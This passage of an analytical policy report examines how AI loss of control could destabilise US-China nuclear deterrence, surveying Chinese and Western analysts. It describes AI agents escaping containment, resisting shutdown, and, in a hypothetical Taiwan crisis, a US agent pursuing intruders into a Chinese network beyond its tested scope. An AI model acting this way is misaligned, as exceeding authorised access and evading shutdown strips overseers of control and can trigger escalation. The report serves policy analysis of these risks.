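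The best evidence that governments misread unauthorized acts predates advanced AI. On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, and advisers in Washington suspected that Moscow had decided to escalate. The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber.

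The opposite error is to excuse a real attack as a malfunction. Horowitz notes how hard it is to signal that a software failure was an accident. Suppose the victim of an attack thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it was deliberate. A guilty government and an innocent one would both say that an agent had malfunctioned, so the statement alone should not change the victim's estimate. If the government also hands over computer logs that a guilty one could have faked only one time in four, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to about 14 percent. But the logs may reveal how the agent got in, so even an innocent government might keep them secret.

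An ambiguous cyberattack usually leaves more time to investigate than a missile warning does. A victim can take five days to find the culprit if there is no crisis. The danger is greatest when the attack disrupts warning or command systems during a crisis, because the victim may fear losing the ability to retaliate if it waits.

### Promises from a government that may not be in control

A promise not to attack is useful only if the government can keep it. If Washington promised Beijing that American AI agents would stay out of Chinese command networks, Chinese leaders might think the president was sincere but doubt that the agents would obey. A more sincere promise would not remove that doubt. The same doubt weakens threats. Deterrence works partly because a country expects to be left alone if it complies with a demand, so it has less reason to comply if an attack may come anyway.

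The evidence that Beijing doubts American control of AI is suggestive at best. In a post before the AI talks planned for September 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV asked whether the United States should investigate its own AI companies before asking China to restrict models. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably sees an American lab rushing out an uncontrollable model as the greatest danger. But this is an inference, and the CCTV post may simply have been a bargaining move.

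Doubts about a company also need not extend to the armed forces. OpenAI's failure to contain its test agents is very weak evidence about American missile crews. And some uncertainty about control can strengthen a threat. Schelling hoped to strengthen threats over Berlin in this way, by raising a risk of nuclear war. But this uncertainty also makes reassurance harder, and leaders usually need to reassure a rival as well as threaten it to end a crisis.

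Doubts about control can be added to the earlier threshold model, in which a government prefers to strike first if the chance of an enemy attack is high enough. The numbers are again only illustrative. In the earlier case with a threshold of 20 percent, being struck first cost 100 and striking first cost 20. Suppose the government believes there is a 10 percent chance of a deliberate attack and, independently, a 15 percent chance of an uncontrolled one that would do as much damage. The chance of at least one is

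1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 0.235.

This 23.5 percent exceeds the threshold, although neither chance does alone. The rival could bring the total back below 20 percent by reducing the perceived chance of a deliberate attack to below about 6 percent or that of an uncontrolled attack to below about 11 percent.

Adding the two chances makes sense only if a first strike would prevent both kinds of attack. It might do so if the uncontrolled attack would come from an automated launch system whose missiles the strike would destroy. But if the threat is AI agents already spreading through computer networks, bombing the government that lost control of them would not stop them. In that case, waiting has an expected loss of 23.5. Striking first means a loss of 20 if the uncontrolled attack never comes and 100 if it does, for an expected loss of 32, so waiting is better. The risk of an uncontrolled attack then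 gives no reason to strike, and striking would be better only if the chance of a deliberate attack were above 20 percent. Frightened leaders could easily miss this distinction and add the two chances anyway.

### Sabotage that looks like war

Under mutual assured AI malfunction, governments would sabotage dangerous AI projects. The saboteur might see this as a limited act to protect everyone from a loss of control. But the victim would see an intruder in its networks or a power failure at a data center, and either could also be the first move in a war. The sabotage would look most like an opening attack if the data center also served the armed forces.

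A saboteur can also choose the wrong target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a government that wrongly believes a particular data center is training its rival's most advanced AI, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. If cyberattacks no longer worked, that government might consider firing missiles at the data center. They add that the arrangement works only if all the main governments already believe in it, and that there may always be "someone who doesn't get the word".

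Preparing for sabotage could also make a loss of control more likely. To keep up, each country would want AI that strongly favored it and could work against its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that this would encourage systems to seek power, although they concede that countries would train AI to serve their own interests anyway.

The record of past cyberattacks is somewhat reassuring. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear program without starting a war, though Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, well-aimed damage, even during wars. If that remains true, most cyber sabotage will be too weak to look like the start of a war.

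### A crisis over Taiwan

A hypothetical crisis shows how these dangers could combine. China announces that its coast guard will inspect every ship bound for Taiwan, and the United States sends two carrier groups. Both militaries have AI agents that hunt for intruders in their own networks. An American commander has heard that the Chinese agents are better and asks to let the American ones pursue intruders into foreign networks, a use that engineers have not finished testing. Fear of falling behind could lead the official responsible to approve the request too early. The official could avoid this mistake by asking for evidence of a Chinese lead and keeping the agents inside American military networks until testing is complete.

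The official approves it. On the fourth day, an agent follows an intruder into a Chinese network that carries both port traffic and messages to a missile brigade. The agent shuts down part of the network, and Chinese commanders lose contact with the brigade for twenty minutes. They have to decide whether Washington cut off their communications to prepare for an attack. A Chinese officer could prevent escalation by checking radar, or another source that doesn't depend on the network, for signs of an imminent American strike. An American operator watching the agent could also have stopped it before it entered the network.

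Instead, the commanders order the launchers to scatter. Washington discovers what its agent has done, switches it off and tells Beijing that the incident was an accident. Chinese leaders think the Americans are either lying or unable to control their own weapons, and both possibilities worry them. Washington could still repair some of the damage by listing the affected systems, sharing enough of the logs to support its account and stopping all similar agents. Horowitz has proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents, modeled on the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, that would encourage such notifications. It would help most if officials had practiced using it in peacetime.

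The Americans send only a short denial. Some Chinese officials conclude that the agents are still running and urge an attack on the data center that hosts them. They intend to remove a dangerous machine, but the center also handles supplies for American forces in the Pacific. When the attack shuts the center down, American officers see their logistics fail while Chinese missile launchers are on the move. Chinese leaders could have demanded a shutdown before they attacked. The American president can still wait for an independent sign of a missile launch, and submarines at sea make waiting much safer.

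The crisis becomes this dangerous only if people miss four opportunities in a row. If they had a 50 percent chance of missing each one, independently of the others, they would miss all four about 1 time in 16. But each miss leaves the next person with less time and more reason to expect the worst. If the chance of a miss rose from 50 percent to 60, 70 and then 80, they would miss all four about 1 time in 6.

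### When shared fear leads to caution

Fear of losing control could also make rivals more careful. Horowitz sees a real possibility that AI's risks will make leaders more cautious about where they use algorithms. A government can want both sides to keep control of their systems even if it does not trust its rival. The Center for American Progress points out that a rogue AI causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The Center wants Washington and Beijing to set up an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings, despite the mixed record of earlier hotlines between them.

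Some evidence suggests that the two sides can at least discuss the problem. In April 2026, three American policy researchers, including a former White House cybersecurity official, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control with Chinese researchers, officials and company representatives. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. They had traveled to China to make the case for talking, so they were likely to be optimistic, and people who attend such meetings may have little influence in a crisis.

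The racing model supports part of the case for cooperation. When two teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero. But in the more hostile races, sharing information about capability raises the risk. Governments therefore have reason to start by sharing methods for controlling AI and to be more careful about revealing how powerful their systems are. This may be difficult, because a method that makes an AI system more reliable can also make it a better weapon.

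During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want the Soviets to lose control of their weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to AI alignment with rivals in the same way. Horowitz likes the idea of an equivalent for AI but is unsure how one would work technically. A lock on a bomb can be separate from the explosive, whereas control of an AI model depends largely on how its developers trained it.

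## How Chinese security analysts describe the danger

Beijing and Washington could more easily share methods for keeping AI under control if they had the same danger in mind. Chinese writing about the danger comes from officials, researchers in or close to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), scholars at universities and state think tanks, and a small group of technical experts on nuclear weapons. Many of these writers think AI will make crises harder to control. They disagree about how much it threatens China's nuclear forces, and they use the term "strategic stability" in two different ways.

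### Two meanings of strategic stability

Chinese experts use "strategic stability" in two senses, which the arms control expert Li Bin describes in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. The broad school means the stability of a whole relationship between states, in which nuclear weapons are one factor among many. Li Bin associates this school with Men Honghua of Tongji University, and it has wide influence among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners. The narrow school, to which Li Bin belongs, means a situation in which neither side has much incentive to launch a nuclear attack or engage in an arms race. It includes technical experts and military scholars such as Lu Yin. Its members often take part in nuclear dialogues, so an American participant could easily overestimate how common their view is in Beijing.

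The broad meaning became official policy in May 2026. On May 14 Xi Jinping proposed a relationship of "constructive strategic stability" to Donald Trump, who endorsed it, according to *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026), from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University. *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, a newsletter that collects the Chinese statements that followed, reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi defined the phrase to mean that the two countries should mainly cooperate, keep competition within proper limits, manage their differences and be able to expect peace.

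Wang's definition does not mention nuclear weapons. A commentary in the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* explained the last element, the expectation of peace, almost entirely in terms of Taiwan. An American official could therefore endorse "strategic stability" with missiles in mind, and Chinese officials could take this as a promise of restraint over Taiwan. Each side might later believe the other had broken its word.

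People who share the narrow meaning of strategic stability can still disagree about what it requires. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, joined unofficial talks on nuclear strategy in Shanghai in March 2024. In Liu's account, translated in Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, a well-known American scholar said that the United States could accept vulnerability to a few Chinese warheads but not to dozens or hundreds. Liu concluded that Americans tend to see stability as the present balance, which China's buildup disturbs, while Chinese scholars see it as a logic of incentives, in which a bigger Chinese arsenal gives Washington less reason to strike first without giving Beijing more. Liu asks whether Americans who still object are planning to use their nuclear advantage for coercion.

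In the earlier threshold model, Liu's buildup would raise Washington's threshold for a first strike from about 20 percent toward 80 percent. That part of the argument is sound as long as China can't destroy American submarines. The inference about coercion is weaker, because Americans could be reluctant without planning to coerce anyone. Li Bin reports another reason for their reluctance, the fear that a China confident in its nuclear deterrent would be more willing to start a conventional war.

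### Compound strategic stability

In 2022 Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting published a model of how AI affects "compound strategic stability", a version of the broad idea of strategic stability. They divided theories of strategic stability into classical, military and compound ones. *The Impact of America's Military AI on China-US Strategic Stability* (Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, 2025) uses this classification to review Chinese research. The last column of the table below adds an example of how AI could matter under each type of theory.

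| Theory | What stability depends on | How AI could disturb it |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Nuclear forces and the incentives to strike or race | Better surveillance exposes mobile missiles |
| Military | Also space, cyber and hypersonic weapons | AI agents break into a command network |
| Compound | Also trade, political trust, personal exchanges, crisis management and the international environment | A dispute over AI chips destroys trust, so leaders interpret an ambiguous alarm as an attack |

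On the compound view, AI could make war more likely without improving any weapon. Ding and Jiang find the framework loose and point out that almost all the studies using it include nuclear weapons anyway. Their objection has some force, because a theory that counts trade, student exchanges and warheads needs a way to weigh them when their effects on stability conflict.

Cai, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, has since described two opposing effects of AI in *Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"?* (The trap is the supposed tendency of a rising power and an established one to go to war.) AI is "enabling" because it increases a state's military, economic and governing capacity, which intensifies competition over technology, standards and public narratives. It is also "disruptive". It blurs the boundaries of war and gives non-state actors a bigger role, but deepens economic and security interdependence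 and encourages technical experts to cooperate across borders. Cai thinks these ties restrain conflict and calls the result "symbiotic competition".

The argument for restraint depends on ties that governments can cut. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, Lu and Cai (2025; Cai is Cai Yue of Tongji University) describe an American policy built around national security, systematic sanctions and reorganized alliances. They still see room for joint work on crisis management and on preventing the spread of AI weapons, but a shared fear of accidents binds the two countries less strongly than a shared supply chain does.

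### A small force that relied on secrecy

Chinese worries about surveillance are older than the AI boom. Li Bin explains that in the 1980s China had so few long-range missiles that they could hardly have survived an attack. It relied on "quantitative ambiguity", keeping the number secret so that no attacker could be confident of having destroyed them all. As American detection improved, secrecy was no longer enough, and China turned to mobile missiles and submarines. AI-aided surveillance threatens both methods, since a system that can find launchers can also help count them.

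According to Li Bin, missile defense alarms Chinese experts most, because it might stop the few weapons that survived an American first strike. Guo Xiaobing of CICIR noted that the Golden Dome was the first time Washington had publicly aimed its strategic defenses at peer or near-peer competitors. Li Bin writes that, from a Chinese perspective, this amounts to publicly abandoning strategic stability.

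Ding and Jiang, who work at universities in Shanghai, add AI to this older argument. They expect it to improve American strike weapons, help the United States find Chinese launchers and submarines, and strengthen American defenses. All three would make an American first strike more attractive. Much of their evidence concerns conventional systems or future plans. For example, they cite Pathfinder, an American program that analyzes data from northern warning sensors, but its demonstrated success was in tracking small drones.

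The two scholars also note plans for the B-21 bomber to fly with or without a crew, and they do not rule out an uncrewed nuclear strike, an option the US Air Force had rejected. Although they worked carefully from public sources, their account is more alarming than the policy supports. A Chinese planner might reply that the Air Force can change its policy faster than China can build a missile.

Military writers have been at least as worried about non-nuclear attacks. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* surveys their work. Zhang Yan of the PLA's National Defense University emphasized in 2018 that long-range conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. A 2021 article in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, warned that drone swarms could get through layered air defenses and destroy China's ability to retaliate, a result it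 called "unilaterally assured destruction". Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology, another PLA institution, feared AI-aided cyberattacks that paralyze nuclear systems before anyone can tell who is responsible. A country that plans to launch on warning would then face even more pressure to use its weapons.

Other Chinese scholars doubt much of this. A 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies* argued that drones with conventional warheads can't destroy hardened silos, have less range than ballistic missiles, and would struggle to find launchers in mountain caves or submarines in the open ocean. Analysts also disagree about underwater drones. A scholar at the University of International Relations in Beijing attributes the interest in AI and submarines to China's small fleet, whose boats perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. But some analysts see an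 opportunity for China to use large numbers of cheap drones to watch the narrow waters through which foreign missile submarines must pass. This would threaten America's ability to retaliate, the same danger that their colleagues fear for China.

AI may weaken deterrence even if every missile would survive a first strike. In *The Trend toward AI in US Military Strategy and Its Impact*, Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) expect it to do so because AI is hard to trace and spreads easily. The threat of retaliation deters attackers who expect to be identified. If several states and criminal groups had similar cyber agents, an attacker might hope that someone else would be blamed.

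### Losing control of a crisis

Much of the Chinese military literature uses "uncontrollable" to describe a crisis or war more often than an AI model that resists its developers. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese articles, mostly by writers affiliated with the PLA or the defense industry. The great majority of these writers worried that faster operations and delegation to machines could make a conflict spiral out of control. They also feared that states racing one another would field systems before testing them properly, and that a malfunction could then lead to what some called "uncontrolled conflict escalation". Others warned that unexplained AI behavior could make nuclear command less reliable.

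These warnings are hard to reconcile with Chinese military doctrine. PLA theorists have written at length about "war situation control", the skill of directing how a conflict develops, though they have been less confident about controlling a nuclear conflict. According to official guidance from 2013, measured escalation can serve political goals. A government that believes it can escalate a little and then stop will take more risks than one that doubts it. If the analysts in Bresnick's review are right, AI makes that belief more dangerous, including for China.

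Ding and Jiang give the most detailed account of how humans might lose control. Washington promises to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, but they expect time pressure and misplaced trust to make that person depend on the machine's judgment. They cite work at Carnegie Mellon University that cut the time for a military decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, although they do not show that anyone has applied it to nuclear launch. They trace the misplaced trust partly to people resenting betrayal by another person more than failure by a machine. People may also assume that the safety checks in an old system have survived in its replacement.

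Ding and Jiang's example from war is Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to select suspected militants as targets in Gaza. Operators said they contributed almost nothing beyond formal approval, which made human control nominal. Ding and Jiang's point applies equally to a Chinese promise of human control.

Ding and Jiang list several reasons why the machine's advice could be wrong, including scarce training data, forged signals and the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces. A less familiar reason is that American developers who assume China is hostile could pass that assumption to the system, which would then recommend attack more readily. They report no test of this claim. The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark offers indirect support, since a model's answers changed considerably when it advised a different country, but the experiment did not examine whether developers' views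 of China affected the answers.

### The case for adoption

Chinese writers who fear American military AI often want China to have more of its own. In a 2018 *PLA Daily* article, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning called "intelligentized" operations (the Chinese term for warfare built around AI) the inevitable direction of development. Wu Mingxi's 2020 book on the subject, from China's National Defense Industry Press, describes faster sensing, decisions and action as keys to victory. Ding and Jiang, who cite both works, suggest that control of AI could become as important to war as control of land or sea, and hope China can use the change to overtake the United States.

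Most of this discussion concerns conventional forces, but some Chinese experts also see uses for AI in nuclear command. China Brief describes proposals for AI to screen early-warning data, separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. A 2021 article in China's *Journal of Intelligence* went further and considered systems that would suggest responses to nuclear threats. Critics answer that good training data would be scarce and that an enemy could corrupt what such models learn.

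Better early warning is useful to a country that promises never to use nuclear weapons first, because its deterrent depends on what it can do after an attack begins. But the US Defense Department believes that China is also building the sensors so that it can launch on warning. Ding and Jiang recommend better early warning to allow more time for decisions, and suggest that China encourage all nuclear states to give up launch on warning. China could do both, but a foreign government that saw only the new radars and satellites could not tell whether they were meant to allow more time or to support launch on warning.

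Ding and Jiang argue that American military AI forces China to respond with more mobile missiles, better concealment and AI of its own. The same reasoning, with the countries reversed, could justify the next American program. They recognize the danger of a spiral, though they blame the United States for starting it, and call for limits on fully autonomous nuclear systems, advance notice of sensitive operations and a promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear systems.

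In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and wants both countries to weigh AI's benefits as well as its risks. Sun proposes that experts break nuclear operations into steps, from deployment to the decision to use a weapon, and identify the risk at each. The governments could then agree on red lines. This would be more useful than a general promise of human control because it would force the governments to say whether software may filter an alarm before a person sees it.

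### How frontier AI entered the debate

Until recently, Chinese discussion of AI and nuclear war focused mainly on military systems. The government's November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, has the same focus. It repeats the no-first-use policy and treats AI, along with outer space and cyberspace, as an emerging field of security governance.

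Officials who regulate Chinese companies were already holding a separate discussion of advanced AI. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that a 2024 national safety framework called for preventing autonomous behavior that could rival human control, and that a 2025 version developed principles to stop AI from "breaking loose". By October 2026 Beijing had issued another framework, which warned that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The 2024 and 2025 frameworks show that Chinese officials took loss of control seriously before the American laboratory incidents of July 2026. All three frameworks are rules for developing and using AI, and they give much less guidance on what one nuclear power should do when another's AI escapes.

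Scholars at Tsinghua have connected the two discussions. Since 2019, CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of Track II dialogue on AI and security. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, warns in the June 2026 collection that governments may increasingly interpret an AI system's failure as a sign of hostile intent. In the same collection, Sun lists loss of control as a non-military risk, alongside false statements by chatbots. Classifying it this way makes loss of control easier to discuss with Americans, but could leave the nuclear danger Xiao describes outside the talks.

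### The CICIR essay of May 2026

The clearest link between frontier AI and great-power stability came from a research group at CICIR's Institute of American Studies. On May 13, 2026, the day Trump arrived in Beijing, the group published an essay on how China and the United States could coexist. According to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the group named AI as an area in which the two countries need to build "constructive strategic stability". The group cited the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to argue that general-purpose AI is advancing rapidly and that managing its risks has become a global issue. It gave Anthropic's Mythos model as an example.

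The group warned that loss of control over AI could cause security problems in several domains, which the newsletter lists as nuclear, biological, information, financial and social. They added that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world toward effective governance. In the newsletter's summary, they do not claim that Mythos has escaped control or changed the nuclear balance, or explain how a loss of control would cause a nuclear problem.

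CICIR's essay *The Great Changes in the World* (2026, translated title) describes the China-US relationship as a whole as having entered a "new phase of strategic stalemate" while the old international order breaks down. It notes that the last such changes of order followed the two world wars. Shi's *How China and the US can coexist peacefully while locked in strategic stalemate* reports the essay's view that the rivalry has gone beyond the preliminary stalemate of Trump's first term and that conflict is becoming more likely.

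*The China-US Strategic Stalemate and China's Strategic Planning in the Trump 2.0 Era* (Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping, 2026) uses "stalemate" to mean a long contest that runs from bilateral relations to global institutions. The term does not mean that China has matched the American nuclear arsenal. Wang and Jiang, who work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, think the contest could lead either to a steadier relationship or to confrontation. In *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, the scholar Wu Xinbo favors stability because it "wins time and space for our development".

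Three weeks later, Li Yan, who directs the president's office at CICIR, drew a different lesson from the same model. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li Yan, 2026) focuses on American power and says little about AI escaping control. Li argues that Anthropic in effect created "an exclusive AI club" by giving Mythos only to selected governments and companies. Being shut out of advanced models, chips and standards would gravely threaten China's national security, Li writes, so China must develop its own. Within a month, people at CICIR had used Mythos to argue both for working with Washington and for depending on it less. China could do both, but a lab racing to build a Chinese Mythos would add to the danger the May essay described.

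Some Chinese scholars also question the comparison with nuclear weapons. In *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue that it stresses how disruptive both technologies are while ignoring how differently they work, and that it treats US-China competition as a new Cold War while overlooking everyone else. The second criticism applies to CICIR's claim that only two countries can lead. A third country's AI agents could also enter a nuclear command network, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind that country.

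By September the official tone had become more defensive. After a week of American warnings that AI could destroy humanity, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The column describes Beijing as more worried about people using AI to tear society apart. In an essay published on September 13, State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for stronger AI security, at a time when Chinese authorities saw closed American models such as Mythos as a national security risk. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so such a call may refer to runaway systems, foreign hackers or social order. But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported the next day that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's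 researchers described.

### Suspicion of American motives

Even Chinese experts who accept the risks may doubt American reasons for raising them. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in Track II talks, reports that some Chinese observers think the United States proposes guardrails that would hold others back when its lead in a technology is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is large. Others ask why a country so worried about frontier AI does not regulate its own companies first.

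The pattern is hard to test because an American offer to negotiate and an American refusal would both confirm it. But it contains some truth. Geopolitechs notes that if Washington made American companies wait for safety reviews, Chinese companies would catch up, so Washington would want Beijing to impose similar delays. An American negotiator could have that motive and still be right about the danger. China might accept a rule that slowed both countries but reject one that locked in their current ranking.

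Inspection is another source of distrust. Foreign experts would need access to a model's training data, its code and the weights that determine its behavior to check it thoroughly. Some Chinese experts fear that joint tests would become a way to spy on Chinese companies. Commitments without inspections would avoid that problem but would be hard to enforce. The newsletter on the AI dialogue summarizes remarks by Cai Cuihong, who favors exchanging incident reports and testing methods but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington alone defines.

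Nuclear scientists have their own reasons for caution. Li Bin recalls that China showed American scientists its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site in the early 1990s. The United States had indicated that it would invite Chinese scientists to its Nevada site in return, but then refused. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his administration asked to remove strategic stability from the agenda of another series of talks. Li Bin leaves out most of the American side, but Chinese organizers who remember this history will reasonably ask whether the next US administration would honor an agreement on AI.

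### What published writing can reveal

Bresnick reviewed academic articles, none of which is official PLA guidance, and saw no sign that Beijing would soon change how it manages crises. China Brief adds that China says little about its nuclear buildup and even less about specific plans for AI in nuclear systems, which limits how well anyone can predict its behavior from these texts. Ding and Jiang, for example, describe American programs in detail but give no comparable account of AI in Chinese nuclear command, though this does not mean that China has none.

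The CICIR essay is better evidence of official thinking than most such essays, because Xi used its main phrase with Trump the day after the essay appeared. This suggests coordination on the phrase, but it doesn't show that Xi had approved, or even read, the passage about losing control of AI. The timing also gave CICIR a reason to stress common interests.

Agreement between Chinese and American scholars is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ding and Jiang take much of their theory from Schelling, Jervis and Van Evera, and many of their facts from American newspapers and the Pentagon. When they reach conclusions familiar in Washington, they may be repeating an American assessment rather than reaching their own. The military authors who contradict PLA doctrine are more informative because they had less to gain from doing so.

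Beijing's actions in a crisis may reveal more than its scholars' publications. China cut military channels after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and its officials did not take the US defense secretary's calls during the 2023 spy balloon incident. Leaders who feared uncontrolled escalation as much as PLA researchers do would have had good reason to keep talking. But both episodes came before the recent debate about frontier AI, and the US and Chinese militaries reopened some channels in late 2023.

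## How Western analysts describe the danger, and how the two views compare

Western thinking about the danger is easier to study than Chinese thinking, but no more unified. Western governments publish more of their plans, and analysts criticize them openly. Nuclear specialists worry mainly about AI that militaries already have or could soon buy. People who study advanced AI worry about a sudden shift in power, or about systems that nobody can control. Skeptics think that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) distracts from what armed forces are doing now.

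These camps overlap, even within one institution. Scharre, who writes about nuclear command, is an executive at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In July 2025, a CNAS commentary called AGI "an arbitrary term" (CNAS, 2025). A year later, CNAS published a long study of how AGI could change US-China rivalry.

### The nuclear specialists

In January 2024, Depp and Scharre argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that AI could strengthen deterrence by improving early warning and helping retaliatory forces survive. They saw the danger in "creeping automation", a series of small additions that together weaken human judgment.

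Depp and Scharre's best example concerns the wording of a report. Suppose an algorithm can recognize a missile being fueled. If its output is "fueling", an analyst will probably look for more information. If its output is "preparing to launch", it already includes an inference that may be wrong. A person is in the loop in both cases, so they ask what American policy means by keeping a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing" a president's decision. It could mean that an officer simply hands the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or that the officer must understand the data and form an independent view.

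They also ask whether the United States should require two algorithms, trained on different data, to agree, as it already requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. This would help against an enemy who had learned to fool one algorithm. But a second algorithm reading the same sensor data would be a weaker check than a second sensor.

Depp and Scharre worry about nuclear-armed drones for another reason. A country that fires a missile has already decided to attack, but it can send a drone on patrol before making that decision, and until then it has to trust the drone's software and radio links. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from southern Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact. In 2011 Iran obtained an American stealth drone. Depp and Scharre want Washington to rule out nuclear weapons on any uncrewed vehicle meant to return.

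Scharre and Depp revisited their 2024 article in June 2026 and reported "modest progress" overall. China had not accepted the principle of human control over nuclear weapons in early 2024, but it did so that November in a joint position with the United States. Scharre and Depp called this a valuable first step. In 2024 they had urged the Pentagon to write detailed guidance soon, but they now described nuclear AI as a low priority for the Pentagon. This is only partly reassuring, because in 2024 they had expected AI to influence nuclear decisions through ordinary intelligence analysis, one of the areas where the Pentagon is now concentrating.

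*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) reports that most published opinion on AI in nuclear systems is unfavorable. Lin used the Perplexity chatbot to search for work published since 2022 and got several hundred results. After setting aside articles by or about the US military, along with uses of AI in arms control, Lin found the rest "predominantly negative". A chatbot search is a rough way to survey a field, and excluding the military probably removed some of AI's supporters.

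The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a nonprofit, interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. The interviews raised the concern that having a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other new technologies can make that person's information less reliable. The 2026 ship case was an example of this, although the decision was not nuclear.

### The analysts of advanced AI

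In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organization, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine that an AI company was about to release the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025) draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd a month earlier. The last column of the table adds a way each of the five problems could affect nuclear stability.

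| Problem | What Mitre has in mind | Possible effect on nuclear stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot retaliate in kind | The victim fears that its nuclear command links will fail next |
| Systemic shifts | AI favors those who search over those who hide, or large numbers over precision | Missile launchers become easier or harder to find |
| Empowered nonexperts | AI acts as a "malicious mentor" to people who want to build dangerous weapons | A small group attacks, and one nuclear power blames another |
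| Artificial entities | An AI system acts outside human control and resists being turned off | A government mistakes the system's actions for a rival's |
| Instability | States race, or attack, because of what they believe about AGI | Fear of decline creates a motive for preventive war |

The list does not rank the problems or estimate how likely they are. Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would disable the enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace, which is much less than disabling its submarines. The fifth problem may be the most immediate, because governments' beliefs alone could cause it. Mitre thinks their perceptions of whether AGI is feasible could matter as much as the technology itself.

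Other AGI specialists emphasize different parts of the problem. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps focuses on the ambiguous period before anyone has AGI, and Miles Brundage stresses the temptation to cut corners on safety. James Fearon expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to persist after AGI arrives.

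CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. It lists new military capabilities and a large-scale loss of control among the ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. The study also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because its owner would still have to put it to use without unacceptable sacrifices.

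Its recommendations are harder to reconcile. It urges Washington to talk with China about AGI, but also to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing it. It also says Washington should be ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. A government can plan for trouble while it negotiates, but a Chinese official who read the whole list could reasonably see preparations for the kind of sabotage that supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction describe.

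People who work on current systems are also starting to worry about uncontrolled AI. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) treats alignment as a problem for national security agencies that want to use today's frontier models. It also notes that the Chinese military is looking to put language models into its own command and intelligence systems.

### The skeptics

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Horowitz and Kahn argue that the United States should treat competition with China as "a marathon, not a sprint". Researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as reaching it. Meanwhile, China is concentrating on using existing AI and aims for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027.

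In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz told ChinaTalk that a Chinese attack to stop American AGI would make sense only if AGI arrived as a sudden jump in capability, coming second was worthless, and China knew what to hit and when. He doubts all three assumptions, and thinks a leader with even slight doubts would rather try to catch up than start a war with a nuclear power. In the earlier bargaining example, this held when retaliation made war very damaging, but not when war did little damage. His argument is stronger as a case that an attack would be foolish than as a case that no frightened government would try one.

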